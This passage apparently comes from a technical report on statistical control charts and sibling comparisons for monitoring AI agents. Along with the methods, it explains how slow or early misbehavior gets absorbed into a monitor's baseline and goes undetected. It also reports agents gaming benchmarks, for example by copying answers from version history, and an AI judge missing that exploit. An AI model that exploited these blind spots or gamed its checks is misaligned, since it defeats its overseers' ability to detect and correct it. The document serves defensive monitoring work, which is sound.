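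They first used two years of operations to predict each patient's risk of dying within 30 days from facts available before surgery, such as age, diabetes and kidney function. The predictions ranged from 2.5% to 86%. They then kept a running total that rises after a death and falls after a survival, but never goes below zero. To detect a doubling of the odds of death, a patient with predicted risk p adds

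- ln(2/(1 + p)) to the total after a death,
- −ln(1 + p) after a survival.

These are the same log-likelihood ratios as in Wald's test, with a different normal rate for every patient. A death adds 0.67 to the total if the patient's risk was 2.5%, but only 0.26 if it was about 54%. The chart signals when the total reaches 4.5. If nothing has changed, it gives a false alarm on average once in 9,600 patients, or about every nine years at this center. If the odds of death double, it signals after an average of 215 patients. A simpler chart of actual minus expected deaths, set to the same false-alarm rate, takes 485.

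Without the adjustment, the chart indicated that trainee surgeons were doing unusually well and that one experienced surgeon was doing badly. Both signals disappeared once the chart included it. The trainees had mostly received easy cases, and when an operation became difficult, a senior surgeon took over and the case went on the senior surgeon's record. An agent that hands its hardest tasks to a person or another agent would get a misleadingly good record for the same reason.

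To apply the method to agents, the operator predicts the chance of an event, such as a deleted file or a failed login, from the type of task, the size of the codebase and the permissions the task needs. The operator can then combine runs of different difficulty in one total. A typical instance contributes one outcome, so a chart that needs 215 outcomes can monitor a deployment but not a single run. For a single run, the operator can use the predicted chance as the mean of the prior.

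The predictions should use only facts fixed before the run starts. The risk score in the surgical study left out the technical difficulty of a patient's arteries. Steiner and colleagues approved of the omission, because surgeons judge that difficulty themselves and could exaggerate it, knowingly or not, until their results always looked better than predicted. An instance that rates the difficulty of its own task could do the same. If all earlier instances cheated on hard tasks, adjusting for difficulty will also make cheating on those tasks look normal.

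### Moving to a new model version

After a model upgrade, the old record can overstate some problems and understate others. In Meta's data, Claude Opus 4.5 ignored instructions less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but got stuck in loops about 65% more often. A baseline from Sonnet 4.5 would have been too lenient about ignored instructions and too strict about loops. The operator also can't measure an upgrade's effect in one deployment and apply it to the rest. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, the same planned upgrade improved one coding agent's score more than twice as much as the others'.

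An operator can run both versions on the same tasks before switching. Detecting that upgrade's effect on the score took about 21 runs of each version. Rare events require far more runs. The operator would need about 3,000 runs of each version to detect the change in loops with 90% power and a 5% false-alarm rate.

Until then, the operator can still use the old record at a reduced weight. A *power prior* does this by raising the probability of the old data to a power w between 0 and 1. For yes-or-no events, each old run then counts as a fraction w of a new one. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* (Bennett, White and colleagues, 2021) gives the resulting prior as Beta(wx + c, wy + d), where x and y are the old counts of runs with and without the event, and c and d describe what the operator believed before seeing any data.

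Suppose 200 of 10,000 runs under the old version altered a test file, as did 25 of the first 500 under the new version. If c and d are negligible, the estimated rate for the new version depends heavily on the weight.

| Weight of the old record | Old runs count as | Estimated rate for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 runs | 2.1% |
| 0.05 | 500 runs | 3.5% |
| 0 | none | 5.0% |

*The Influence of Baseline Marijuana Use on Treatment of Cocaine Dependence*, a clinical study that used power priors, gives two reasons for discounting old data. A very large old data set can overwhelm a small new one, and the two samples may differ in ways nobody measured. Bennett and colleagues point out that the weight given to the old data is hard to choose because it expresses how well the old and new data will agree, and it must be set before the new data exist.

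Other methods use the new data to adjust how much weight the old record gets. A *robust mixture prior* combines the old record with a vague prior that treats every rate as equally likely. If the operator starts with 90% of the weight on the old record, the 25 test-altering runs reduce that weight to about 15%, and the estimate becomes 4.7%.

That is sensible in a clinical trial, where a disagreement suggests that the old patients were different, but it is risky in monitoring. The increase from 2% to 5% may itself be the misbehavior, and the mixture prior moves the baseline nearly all the way to the new rate. A person should therefore find out why the rate rose before the operator raises the baseline.

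### When the record misleads

An agent's baseline can shift between testing and deployment because the mix of tasks changes, even if the agent stays the same. Milletarì and Kundu give the example of an agent that succeeds at one task 20% of the time and at another 80%. If the first task makes up three-quarters of the work, the overall success rate is 35%. If the proportions are reversed, it is 65%. More test runs with the wrong mix give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate. The operator can reweight the test results by task type, provided that testing covered every type. Reweighting doesn't help if the agent recognizes tests and behaves differently in them.

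A prior can also be so strong that the new run barely changes the estimate. Suppose the operator adds all the old counts to the prior and gets Beta(200, 9,800) instead of Beta(2, 98). Both have an average of 2%. If the monitor flags an instance when its estimated rate reaches 5%, then 4 suspicious-looking actions out of 20 are enough with the weaker prior. With the stronger one, the estimate would reach only 2.2% even if all 20 looked suspicious. A longer record should make the estimates of a and b more accurate, but it shouldn't make their sum larger unless the runs are more alike.

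Erto (2015), in *A first look at the performances of a Bayesian chart to monitor*, tests a chart that compares the strength of wood from two production processes. After a training period, he raised the later measurements from one process by 15%. With 10 training samples, the chart signaled at the 12th new sample. With 20 or 30, it didn't signal within the 15 samples available. He then used all the training samples to set the alarm limits but kept only the last ten in the prior. With 20 training samples, the chart now signaled at the 10th new sample, and with 30, at the 5th. The exact numbers are weak evidence because he used a single data set and created the extra training samples by resampling the first ten. Still, the result suggests that an operator can use a long history to set the alarm limits without including all of it in the prior for a new run.

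If a prior gives zero probability to values outside some range, no amount of evidence can move the estimate out of that range, as Erto, Pallotta and Mastrangelo (2013) note in *A Semi-Empirical Bayesian Chart to Monitor Weibull Percentiles*.

The hardest failure to notice is misbehavior already present in the record of earlier runs. Bourazas, Sobas and Tsiamyrtzis (2023) warn in *Predictive ratio CUSUM (PRC)* that undetected shifts in the calibration data contaminate the estimates and misplace the alarm limits. Even a fairly small amount of contamination can cause this. Suppose 90% of the earlier runs followed Beta(2, 98), but in the other 10% the agent misbehaved and 30% of its actions looked suspicious. The average rises from 2% to 4.8%, and the variance between runs rises about 37-fold. Under a prior fitted to this record, the chance of 5 or more suspicious-looking actions out of 20 is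 about 6% instead of 0.045%. To keep the apparent false-alarm rate at 1 in 10,000, the monitor could not raise an alarm until 17 or 18 of 20 actions looked suspicious.

The operator can have reviewers check a random sample of the earlier runs and remove the bad ones before fitting the prior. In this example, they would find at least one bad run in a sample of 50 more than 99% of the time, provided they can recognize one. If only one run in 1,000 were bad, the sample would probably contain none, but so few bad runs would also distort the prior much less.

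## Control charts that learn their baseline as they run

A new deployment has no earlier runs to build a prior from, and runs from before a model upgrade may mislead. The operator can still compare an instance's later actions with its first ones. Industrial statisticians have worked on this kind of comparison for decades, because a factory that makes forty parts to order has much the same problem as an operator whose agent takes forty actions.

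### Control charts and the CUSUM

A *control chart* plots measurements in order and raises an alarm when one crosses a limit. The oldest type, the Shewhart chart, puts its limits three standard deviations above and below the mean. It checks each measurement separately, so it is slow to detect a small but lasting increase.

The cumulative sum chart, or *CUSUM*, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small excesses:

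C_n = max(0, C_{n−1} + U_n − k).

Here U_n is the number of standard deviations by which the nth measurement exceeds the mean, and C_0 is 0. The allowance k makes the total fall back toward zero while the process is *in control* (following its baseline). The chart raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold h. Operators usually set k to half the shift they want to detect. A second total can track decreases in the same way. The risk-adjusted chart for surgeons is also a CUSUM, with log-likelihood ratios in place of U_n − k.

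Suppose k is 0.25 and h is 8. If an agent's monitor scores rise by one standard deviation, the total grows by 0.75 per action on average and reaches the threshold after about 11 actions.

This calculation requires the true mean and standard deviation. The operator usually estimates them in a separate learning phase, when the process is believed to be in control, and then holds them fixed. A short learning phase leads to more false alarms. Huberts, Schoonhoven and Does (2019), in *The effect of continuously updating control chart limits on control chart performance*, simulated a CUSUM on samples of five measurements each. The chart gave false alarms at 0.28% of later samples after a learning phase of 2,000 samples, and at 2.5% after a learning phase of only 5. A chart with estimated parameters needs many hundreds of readings before it behaves like one with known parameters, according to Lombard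 and Hawkins (2019) in *CUSUM Average Run Length*, but most agent runs end long before producing that many.

### The self-starting CUSUM

Douglas Hawkins proposed a CUSUM without a separate learning phase in 1987. It estimates the baseline from the run itself and tests each new observation against everything before it. Suppose the run has produced n observations with mean x̄ and standard deviation s. For the next observation, x, the monitor takes these steps:

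1. Calculate T = (x − x̄)/s.
2. Multiply T by √(n/(n + 1)). If the observations are independent and normally distributed, the result follows Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. This distribution has heavier tails than the normal one, which allows for the error in x̄ and s.
3. Find the standard normal value with the same tail probability: U = Φ⁻¹(F(T√(n/(n + 1)))), where F is the cumulative t distribution and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.
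4. Add U − k to the total, replace a negative total with zero, and raise an alarm if the total exceeds h.
5. Include x in the mean and standard deviation before the next observation arrives.

Testing can begin with the third observation. Suppose an agent's first five scores are 2, 3, 2, 4 and 3, and the sixth is 5. The first five have a mean of 2.8 and a standard deviation of 0.84, so T is 2.6. Step 3 reduces this to 1.8, because five scores are weak evidence of what is normal. If there were 50 earlier scores with the same mean and standard deviation, step 3 would reduce T only to 2.5.

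While the process is in control, the U values are independent and exactly standard normal, whatever the true mean and spread, so the operator can use the thresholds for a CUSUM with a known baseline. Other statisticians had objected that two users with different first readings would get different false-alarm rates, but Lombard and Hawkins reply that this happens only if a user repeatedly restarts the chart from the same first readings. With fresh readings for every run, the differences average out. Short-lived instances meet this condition because each one supplies its own first readings. An operator who saved the first ten scores of one instance and reused them for the whole fleet would no longer be guaranteed the intended false-alarm rate.

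### The Predictive Ratio CUSUM and the outlier chart

The *Predictive Ratio CUSUM* of Bourazas and colleagues is a Bayesian version that can start from a prior. Before each observation, it makes one prediction from the prior and the data so far, and a second that shifts the estimated parameter by the amount the operator wants to detect. It then adds the logarithm of the ratio between the two predicted probabilities for that observation to its total.

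For actions labeled ordinary or suspicious-looking, let the current distribution of the suspicious-action rate be Beta(a, b), and suppose the operator wants to detect a k-fold increase in the odds. The additions are

- ln(k(a + b)/(ka + b)) for a suspicious-looking action,
- ln((a + b)/(ka + b)) for an ordinary one.

With the Beta(2, 98) prior and k = 3, a suspicious-looking action initially adds 1.06 to the total and an ordinary action subtracts 0.039, close to the 1.10 and 0.042 in Wald's test. These amounts change during the run. After 5 suspicious-looking actions out of 20, the distribution is Beta(7, 113) and the amounts are 0.99 and 0.11. Each ordinary action now lowers the total almost three times as much as at the start, because the chart's estimate of this instance's normal rate of suspicious-looking actions has risen.

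Bourazas and colleagues compared the two charts on sequences of 50 observations, with shifts after 10, 25 or 40 of them. The Predictive Ratio CUSUM detected a larger share of the shifts in every case, even without an informative prior. This was partly because the data were counts, which the self-starting CUSUM converts only roughly to normal values. Both charts did best when the shift came in the middle, because an early shift left too little data to estimate the baseline and a late one left too few observations to detect the change.

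The Predictive Control Chart is better suited than a CUSUM to detecting a single extreme event, such as one tool call that uploads a hundred times the usual amount of data, because it tests each observation separately instead of keeping a running total. In the lecture notes *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) recommends running it alongside the Predictive Ratio CUSUM. The operator then has to divide the allowed false alarms between the two charts.

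Even an extreme event is hard to confirm early in a run. In one example, a chart that uses the same t conversion has an outlier of 4.5 standard deviations at the eleventh observation. If the first ten have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the outlier's converted value is only 3.1, just above that chart's limit of 3.02.

### How long detection takes

Bourazas (2024), in *A comparative study of self-starting CUSUM control charts for location shifts*, measured how quickly these charts detect a lasting shift in the mean of normal data. He simulated 10,000 sequences for each case. He also set the thresholds to give an *average run length* of 370, meaning that an in-control process produces 370 observations on average before a false alarm. The self-starting CUSUM with k = 0.25 had these average delays, counted in observations after the shift:

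| Size of the shift | After 10 clean observations | After 20 | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 289 | 208 | 91 | 46 |
| 1 standard deviation | 140 | 36 | 12.7 | 10.9 |
| 1.5 standard deviations | 41 | 9.5 | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| 2 standard deviations | 12 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 4.8 |

For detecting a shift of one standard deviation, 50 clean observations are nearly as good as 100, but 10 are far too few. The median coding session measured by Zhu and colleagues has only 25 tool calls. In a run of that length, once the chart has learned even a rough baseline, only large shifts can trigger an alarm before the run ends.

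A weak prior speeds up detection when the chart has seen few clean observations. When a one-sigma shift began after 10 clean observations, the Predictive Ratio CUSUM took about 114 more observations on average to detect it with a prior worth four observations, compared with 158 without the prior. When the shift began after 50 clean observations, the difference was less than one observation. Bourazas centered the prior on the true mean and variance, so an operator with a less accurate prior would gain less.

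The choice of k matters more in a short run than in a long one. When Bourazas raised k to 0.5, the self-starting CUSUM took 3.8 observations instead of 4.8 to detect a two-sigma shift that came after 100 clean observations, but 37 instead of 12 when the shift came after only 10.

### False alarms in a run that ends

Even with an average run length of 370, an agent that takes only 100 actions has a substantial chance of triggering a false alarm. As with repeated 3σ checks, the chance of at least one grows with each action, reaching about 24% by the 100th if the risk is the same at every action. The chance is somewhat lower for a CUSUM, because its total starts at zero and takes time to climb, but a deployment with 500 such runs a day could still have around 100 false alarms a day.

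Nguyen, Masereel and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Ratio of two Normal Variables using EWMA Type Control Charts*, note that the average run length is not well defined when production stops after a fixed number of inspections, I. They use a truncated version, which counts a run without an alarm as I + 1. This measure is hard to interpret. For a run of 100 inspections with a constant chance of a false alarm at each, a truncated average of 100 means that about 2% of good runs raise an alarm, while an average of 100.995 means that 1 in 10,000 do.

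The operator should therefore set the threshold directly from the probability that a good run of the expected length ever raises an alarm. Bourazas and colleagues did this in their comparison by simulating 100,000 in-control sequences and choosing thresholds that 5% of them crossed within 50 observations. *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes* (Ross, 2026) also simulates future in-control sequences, but varies the baseline between simulations to reflect uncertainty about it.

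A strict limit on false alarms makes detection much slower. A CUSUM that detects only increases, with k = 0.5, needs a threshold h of about 4 to average 370 actions before a false alarm. Limiting false alarms to about 1 in 10,000 runs of 100 actions requires an h of about 12. This raises the average delay in detecting a one-sigma shift from 8 or 9 actions to about 24, even when the baseline is known exactly.

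### A shift can become part of the baseline

A self-starting chart includes every new observation in its baseline, including the bad ones. Suppose an agent reads an attacker's instructions after m clean actions, and its scores then rise by δ standard deviations. After j further actions, the running mean has risen by about jδ/(m + j), so the next bad action's score exceeds the baseline by only δm/(m + j). With 10 clean actions and a shift of one standard deviation, the excess falls to half a standard deviation after 10 bad actions and to a quarter after 30. The excess then equals an allowance of k = 0.25, and the chart's cumulative sum stops growing.

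If the growth of the running standard deviation is ignored, the total gains roughly

m(δ ln(δ/k) − δ + k)

before it stops. For 10 clean actions this is about 6.4, while an average run length of 370 requires a threshold of about 8. Random variation carries some runs over the threshold, but the average run never reaches it. If the chart misses the shift, it later raises an alarm only by chance, which is why the average delay in Bourazas's simulations is as long as 140 observations. With 50 clean actions, the same calculation predicts an alarm after about 13 bad ones, close to the 12.7 he found.

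Bourazas and colleagues call the period before the chart absorbs a change into its baseline the "window of opportunity". If an operator ignores the first alarm, the total may drop back below the threshold while the misbehavior continues. On a chart with a fixed baseline, the alarm would tend to persist.

Setting the threshold for 1 false alarm in 10,000 runs makes the chart much more likely to absorb a shift into its baseline. With k = 0.5 and h = 12, the agent needs about 62 clean actions before a one-sigma shift would push the average total over the threshold.

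### Misbehavior from the first action

The formula for T shows why a chart based only on an agent's own run cannot detect that the agent has been rewriting tests since its first step. Adding three points to every score raises both x and x̄ by three, so T does not change. A longer run does not help, since it only makes the estimate of the bad baseline more precise.

The only remedy is information from outside the run. The Predictive Ratio CUSUM can take this from a prior based on earlier runs, which acts like a set of clean observations made before the first action. By the calculation above, with a prior worth four observations, the average total would reach only about 2.5 after a one-sigma shift, and the threshold is 8. Reaching the threshold would take a prior worth about 13 observations. A Beta(2, 98) prior, which counts as 100 actions, would be much harder for the run's own data to outweigh.

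Ross goes further and never updates the reference distribution during monitoring. This prevents absorption because new observations cannot change what counts as in control, but the operator needs a good reference before the run begins.

### Updating the baseline more cautiously

If no such reference exists, the operator can at least slow the absorption. *On Monitoring High-Dimensional Processes with Individual Observations* (Ebadi, Chenouri and Steiner, 2021) describes a self-starting chart that adds an observation to the baseline only after classifying it as in control. This keeps out extreme values but does little against an agent whose actions each look only slightly worse than normal, because nearly all of them pass.

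Capizzi and Masarotto (2019), in *CautiousLearning*, delay updating the baseline instead. Suppose the monitor waits 15 actions before it adds an action to the baseline. For the first 15 actions after a one-sigma shift, the baseline then contains no shifted actions, so each action adds the full 0.75 to the total, enough to reach a threshold of 8 on average.

Delayed updating also makes a mistaken baseline last longer. The mean of 10 observations has a standard error of 0.32 standard deviations, which is larger than an allowance of 0.25. In about one well-behaved run in five, the estimated mean would be so low that the CUSUM total would tend to rise until the baseline was updated. Zago and Capizzi, in *Cautious learning*, describe fixed and continuously updated baselines as opposite ends of a trade-off between bias and variance. Delayed updating lies between the two, but changing the delay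 cannot make 10 observations as informative as 50.

Results from Huberts and colleagues suggest that it also matters whether someone can investigate alarms. In one simulation, the CUSUM kept updating its baseline while the process was repeatedly liable to shift by three standard deviations. Its average in-control run length afterward was 344 when the operator could trace each real alarm to its origin and remove the bad data, and 178 when the operator could not. The Shewhart chart was safe to update either way because it caught such large shifts almost immediately, so little bad data entered its baseline. With shifts of half a standard deviation, however, it was more vulnerable than the CUSUM.

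### Which agent signals fit

The self-starting CUSUM assumes independent, normally distributed observations with a constant mean and spread. Data from an agent that sorts one support ticket after another may come fairly close to meeting these assumptions. Possible signals include the average monitor score per ticket and the logarithm of the time or word count per ticket. Averaging over several actions brings the scores closer to a normal distribution but leaves fewer observations.

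Most longer tasks have phases. A coding agent reads files, then edits them, then runs tests, and its typical scores can change at each stage. The chart would register the first edit as a shift, and its baseline might already include that shift by the time the agent did something wrong. Other signals have a trend even when nothing is wrong. For example, the amount of text a model processes at each step grows as the conversation gets longer. Retries also violate the assumption that observations are independent.

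If the first three individual scores on a scale from 1 to 10 are all 1, the standard deviation is zero and T is undefined. Lombard and Hawkins also consider self-starting CUSUMs of this type fully satisfactory only for normally distributed data. An alternative that doesn't require such data is to use the rank of each score among all the scores so far. The rank-based charts in Bourazas's lecture notes need a warm-up of at least 50 observations, although Lombard and Hawkins mention versions that need none. Ranks don't solve the problem of phases, because scores from a new phase may all rank high.

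The operator can account for phases by predicting each action's score from the kind of step and what came before it, then charting the prediction errors. The predictions must be based on earlier runs, so the chart no longer depends only on the instance's own data.

### Evidence from AI agents

There appears to be no published test of a self-starting chart within single runs of AI agents. The delays above come from simulated data that meet the charts' assumptions, so the charts would probably perform worse on real agents.

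The closest evidence comes from *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026), which tested CUSUM alarms on 2,823 agent runs. The monitor learns from healthy runs to predict an agent's next step, and the CUSUM adds up the unusually large prediction errors. Dubey set the alarm threshold using the highest total from each run in a separate healthy set, so the false-alarm rate applies to a whole run.

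The method needed several steps after a failure began to detect it. On a collection of agent runs from another project, it caught 51% of the failures with at least nine steps remaining in the run and none of those with three or fewer. Because 61% of the failures had three or fewer steps remaining, it detected under 5% of all failures at an allowed false-alarm rate of 5%. Dubey also found that monitors based on how surprising each step was all missed slow drift away from the agent's goal.

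His results also show why an operator might want a self-starting chart. When he calibrated the monitor on one model and used it on another with the same tasks and tools, it flagged 75% of healthy runs and ranked failed runs above healthy ones hardly better than chance. It performed well again when he calibrated it on healthy runs from the second model. A self-starting chart would not need a baseline from another model, but it could learn only from the steps before the failure.

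In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) observed a chart absorbing a gradual change into its baseline in a simulation of five agents that exchanged answers over hundreds of steps. After step 400, one agent began giving a meaningless reply to a growing share of questions, eventually 75%. The chart's limits were calculated from the previous 200 steps. When the agent changed over 10 steps, the chart raised a clear alarm. When it changed over 800 steps, the limits shifted too and the chart's values mostly stayed within them, while the other agents' answers became steadily less accurate. Fixed limits gave repeated false alarms as the agents learned new facts. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off between flagging legitimate learning and missing a sufficiently slow attacker.

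## Comparing and pooling sibling instances

An operator running many sibling instances can compare each one with the others, without waiting for a single run to build up a baseline. The siblings can help the operator determine whether one instance behaves differently from the rest, and whether some are misbehaving even though no single one looks odd enough to flag.

### Peer group analysis

Banks have long had to find unusual accounts among millions of ordinary ones. *Peer group analysis* compares an account with other accounts that normally behave like it. Bolton and Hand (2002), in *Statistical Fraud Detection*, suggest using the method, which they had introduced a year earlier, to detect money laundering. Weston, Adams and colleagues (2007), in *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group analysis*, tested it on about 4,000 credit card accounts, using these steps:

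1. Summarize each account's behavior by the average amount spent, the number of transactions and the variety of merchants.
2. For each account, find the 100 active accounts whose summaries were most similar in the past.
3. Every midnight, summarize the last seven days for the account and its peers.
4. Calculate how far the account is from the average of its peers, and flag it if the distance exceeds a threshold.

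The distance in step 4 is the *Mahalanobis distance*,

√((y − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (y − μ)),

where y is the account's summary, μ is the average summary of its peers, and C is the covariance matrix, which describes how the measurements vary together. With a single measurement, this is just the number of standard deviations from the average. With several, it also takes account of which combinations are normal. Suppose coding agents that read more files also tend to edit more, with a correlation of 0.9. An agent two standard deviations above average on both has a distance of only 2.1, because it probably has a large task. An agent two standard deviations above average on reading and two below on editing has a distance of 8.9.

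Of the accounts Weston and colleagues tested, 6% were defrauded during the final month. The researchers compared each account both with its peers and with all the other accounts, and concluded that peer groups can reveal frauds that do not look unusual in the whole population. The same should be true of agents. Two hundred database queries may be ordinary in a fleet that includes agents running migrations but very unusual for an agent that fixes tests.

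A new instance has no past behavior to identify its peers by, but its siblings are known in advance to be peers, like employees with the same job description. Because instances start at different times, the operator should compare them at the same stage, for example after 20 actions.

Some accounts have no good peers. Weston and colleagues propose checking for this by measuring how closely an account's peers followed it in the past. An operator could similarly check how much earlier runs of a task type differed. If they differed widely, comparing siblings will detect little. Bolton and Hand warn that statistics alone can seldom establish fraud. Similarly, a sibling that behaves differently from the rest may simply have received the only difficult task.

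### Leaving the suspect out of its own baseline

Suppose ten siblings contact 2, 3, 2, 4, 3, 3, 2, 4, 3 and 9 outside servers. The mean is 3.5 and the standard deviation is 2.07, so the last instance is only 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. A 3σ rule does not flag it, because its own 9 has raised both the mean and the standard deviation. No value in a pool of n can be more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the pool's mean. With ten siblings the limit is 2.85, so a 3σ rule can never flag an instance, however many servers it contacts.

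*Leave-one-out comparison* solves this by calculating the baseline from the other nine siblings. Their mean is 2.9 and their standard deviation is 0.78, so the last instance is 7.8 standard deviations above their mean. The calculation is the same as in the self-starting CUSUM, with siblings in place of earlier actions, and needs the same correction for small samples. For a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 with normally distributed data, the operator must set the alarm threshold at 6.3 standard deviations with ten other siblings, but at 3.9 with a hundred.

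More siblings make the baseline more accurate, but they add no evidence about the run being checked. Even with a perfect baseline and the same false-alarm rate, an alarm based on one score per run would catch only about 0.3% of runs whose scores are one standard deviation too high.

### Baselines that tolerate some bad siblings

Leaving one instance out is not enough if two are bad. If the ninth sibling also contacts 9 servers, each bad instance is part of the other's baseline, so both are now only 2.5 standard deviations above the rest. Statisticians call this *masking*. The opposite problem, *swamping*, occurs when bad members distort the baseline so much that good ones look odd.

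Operators usually fix this by replacing the mean with the median. To measure the spread, the operator takes each value's distance from the median, finds the median of those distances, and multiplies it by 1.48 so that it matches the standard deviation for normal data. In the example, the median is 3 and the spread is 1.48, so both bad instances are about 4 spreads above the median and a threshold of 3 spreads flags them.

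The *breakdown point* of an estimate is the smallest share of bad data that can move it arbitrarily far. It is practically zero for the mean, since one extreme value is enough, and 50% for the median, the highest possible for an estimate of this kind. Smaller shares still shift the median. If 10% of the siblings have very high scores, it rises by 0.14 standard deviations of the normal scores, compared with 0.43 at 25% and nearly 1 at 40%. Once more than half are bad, the median can reflect the misbehavior, and the good siblings may look like the outliers.

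With this protection, however, the median needs about 57% more siblings than the mean to reach the same precision when the data are normally distributed. The robust spread also fails for rare events. If more than half the siblings contact no outside server, the spread is zero, and a single harmless connection looks infinitely unusual. A population prior for the connection rate is more suitable in that case.

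Another option is to remove suspicious peers before estimating the baseline. Weston and colleagues reason that an account that has strayed far from its own peer group should not help define normal behavior for others that day, so they keep only the 75% of each group's members that are closest to their own peers. If more than a quarter of the members are bad, some will remain.

### Finding an odd group with Hodoscope

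All these comparisons require the operator to decide what to measure. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, present a tool for finding misbehavior that nobody has thought to look for. It compares groups of runs, such as runs of two models on the same tasks, and shows a person which actions are unusually common in one group. It works as follows:

1. An AI model describes every action in about ten words, plus a similar phrase for its likely purpose. It leaves out the names of files and projects, so that searches for a function in two different programs get nearly the same description.
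2. A second model converts each description into an *embedding*, a list of 3,072 numbers that is similar for descriptions with similar meanings.
3. An algorithm called t-SNE places the embeddings on a two-dimensional map, with similar actions close together.
4. The tool estimates how densely each group's actions cover every part of the map. For each group, it subtracts the average density of the other groups.
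5. A person reads individual actions, starting where the difference is largest. The suggested order also spreads the choices across the map, to avoid showing the same behavior again and again.

With K groups, the difference for group g at point p on the map is

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (1/(K − 1)) × Σ f_h(p),

where f is a group's density and the sum covers every other group h. A high value means only that the behavior is distinctive. The person has to decide whether it is wrong.

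Zhong and colleagues tested the tool on three collections totaling more than 63,000 actions. In each, they counted how many actions from the misbehaving group a reviewer would have to read to reach the first confirmed case of misbehavior.

| | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaving group | MiniMax-M2.5 | GPT-5 on impossible tasks | iQuest-Coder-V1 |
| Comparison | 14 other models | GPT-5 on the original tasks | 4 other models |
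| Share of the group's actions that were clear misbehavior | 17.3% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Actions read in Hodoscope's order | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Actions read without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Actions read in random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

The reviewer reached a confirmed case within about four actions on average, 6 to 23 times sooner than in random order. However, comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. On the other two, the tool did almost as well by starting with the most common kinds of action in the misbehaving group. The counts also assume that the reviewer is already looking at the right group, and Commit0 had fifteen groups to choose from.

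Commit0 is a benchmark that removes code from a software project and asks agents to write it again. The tool showed an unusual concentration of version history commands in MiniMax-M2.5's runs, which led to the discovery that the agent had been copying the original code from the project's history. After the maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and its average running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds. Four other models each lost about 12.5 points. All the scores are close to multiples of one-sixteenth, so 12.5 points may represent only two tasks, but MiniMax-M2.5's larger drop is much harder to explain by chance.

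A similar exploit on SWE-bench shows why an AI judge may not be enough. Zhong and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to judge an action in which an agent searched the version history for the correct answer. The judge rated the action as not suspicious, calling it "a routine investigation step", but flagged it when given a description of the known exploit. This test covered one action and one judge, so it does not show how often judges miss such exploits. The command is routine in ordinary programming and becomes suspicious only when one group uses it far more than others or when the judge has information about where the answers are.

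An operator can add newly discovered examples of cheating to a judge's instructions, but should test the result. Six examples from ImpossibleBench improved two weaker judges, but GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger judge, went from catching 86% of cheating runs to 58% at a 5% false-alarm rate. The examples may have drawn its attention away from other kinds of cheating.

The tool is cheap enough for regular use. Processing 11,855 actions cost about $35. At that rate, processing 500 instances a day with 25 actions each would cost about $37 a day, plus the reviewer's time.

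To use this method on siblings, the operator has to divide them into groups, perhaps by prompt version, customer or type of task. The published tests compared different models or different task conditions, so they don't show how well it works within one deployment. A single instance that leaks a password would probably escape notice, because one unusual action does not form a visible cluster. The difference between groups also shrinks if the misbehavior is equally common in all of them.

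### Weak misbehavior spread over many siblings

Suppose 1,000 siblings each finish with one monitor score. Normal scores follow a bell curve, and the operator knows its mean and standard deviation. One hundred of the siblings misbehave in a way that raises their scores by one standard deviation. Many of the other 900 score more than one standard deviation above the mean by chance.

A rule that judges each instance separately needs a strict threshold. To keep the chance of any false alarm across the fleet's 1,000 runs at 5%, the operator can allow each run a false-alarm probability of only 0.05/1,000, or 1 in 20,000. This sets the threshold at 3.89 standard deviations. Each of the 100 misbehaving runs has about a 0.19% chance of exceeding it, so the chance of catching at least one is about 18%.

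The fleet's average provides much stronger evidence. The 100 bad runs raise it by 0.1 standard deviations, and the standard error for 1,000 independent scores is only 1/√1,000, or about 0.032 standard deviations. The increase is about 3.2 standard errors. An alarm set at 1.645 standard errors detects an increase of this size about 93% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate.

This is called a *sum test* because it adds the evidence from all the siblings. Another version, Fisher's method, takes each run's *p-value*, the chance that a normal run would score at least as high, and adds up −2 ln p over all the runs.

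An operator can use a sum test to decide whether a review is worthwhile, but not to identify the bad instances. Of the ten highest-scoring siblings in the example, five or six would be misbehaving on average, compared with one in a random sample of ten. If reviewers can recognize the misbehavior in the logs, they should find a case quickly.

The operator needs all the scores in one place. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* describes a customer-service company that monitors its general-support agents and account-management agents separately. General-support agents resolve 84% of their cases without help and account-management agents resolve 69%. Both rates are within their usual ranges, so each monitoring team reports normal operations. Account-management agents send 7% of their cases to general support, but neither team could tell from its own figures whether some of those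 cases were going back and forth between the two groups.

### Higher criticism

The fleet average is a poor measure when only a few siblings misbehave strongly. A third approach is to count how many siblings exceed a moderate threshold. Among 1,000 normal runs, about 6 should be more than 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. An alarm at 12 or more has a false-alarm rate of about 2.5%. The calculation below compares this test with the other two, which each have a 5% false-alarm rate.

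| Misbehaving siblings out of 1,000 | Rise in their scores | Judging each run separately | Counting scores above 2.5 | Fleet average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 standard deviation | 18% | 57% | 93% |
| 30 | 2 standard deviations | 59% | 86% | 60% |
| 10 | 3 standard deviations | 87% | 70% | 24% |

Counting is best in the middle case, even though its false-alarm rate is lower. But the best threshold depends on how many siblings misbehave and how strongly, and the operator doesn't know either of these.

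*Higher criticism* avoids having to choose one. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, take the name from a story by the statistician John Tukey. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone should produce 12.5. Tukey proposed testing whether the number of significant results is itself unusually high. Donoho and Jin do this at many levels at once and take the largest excess:

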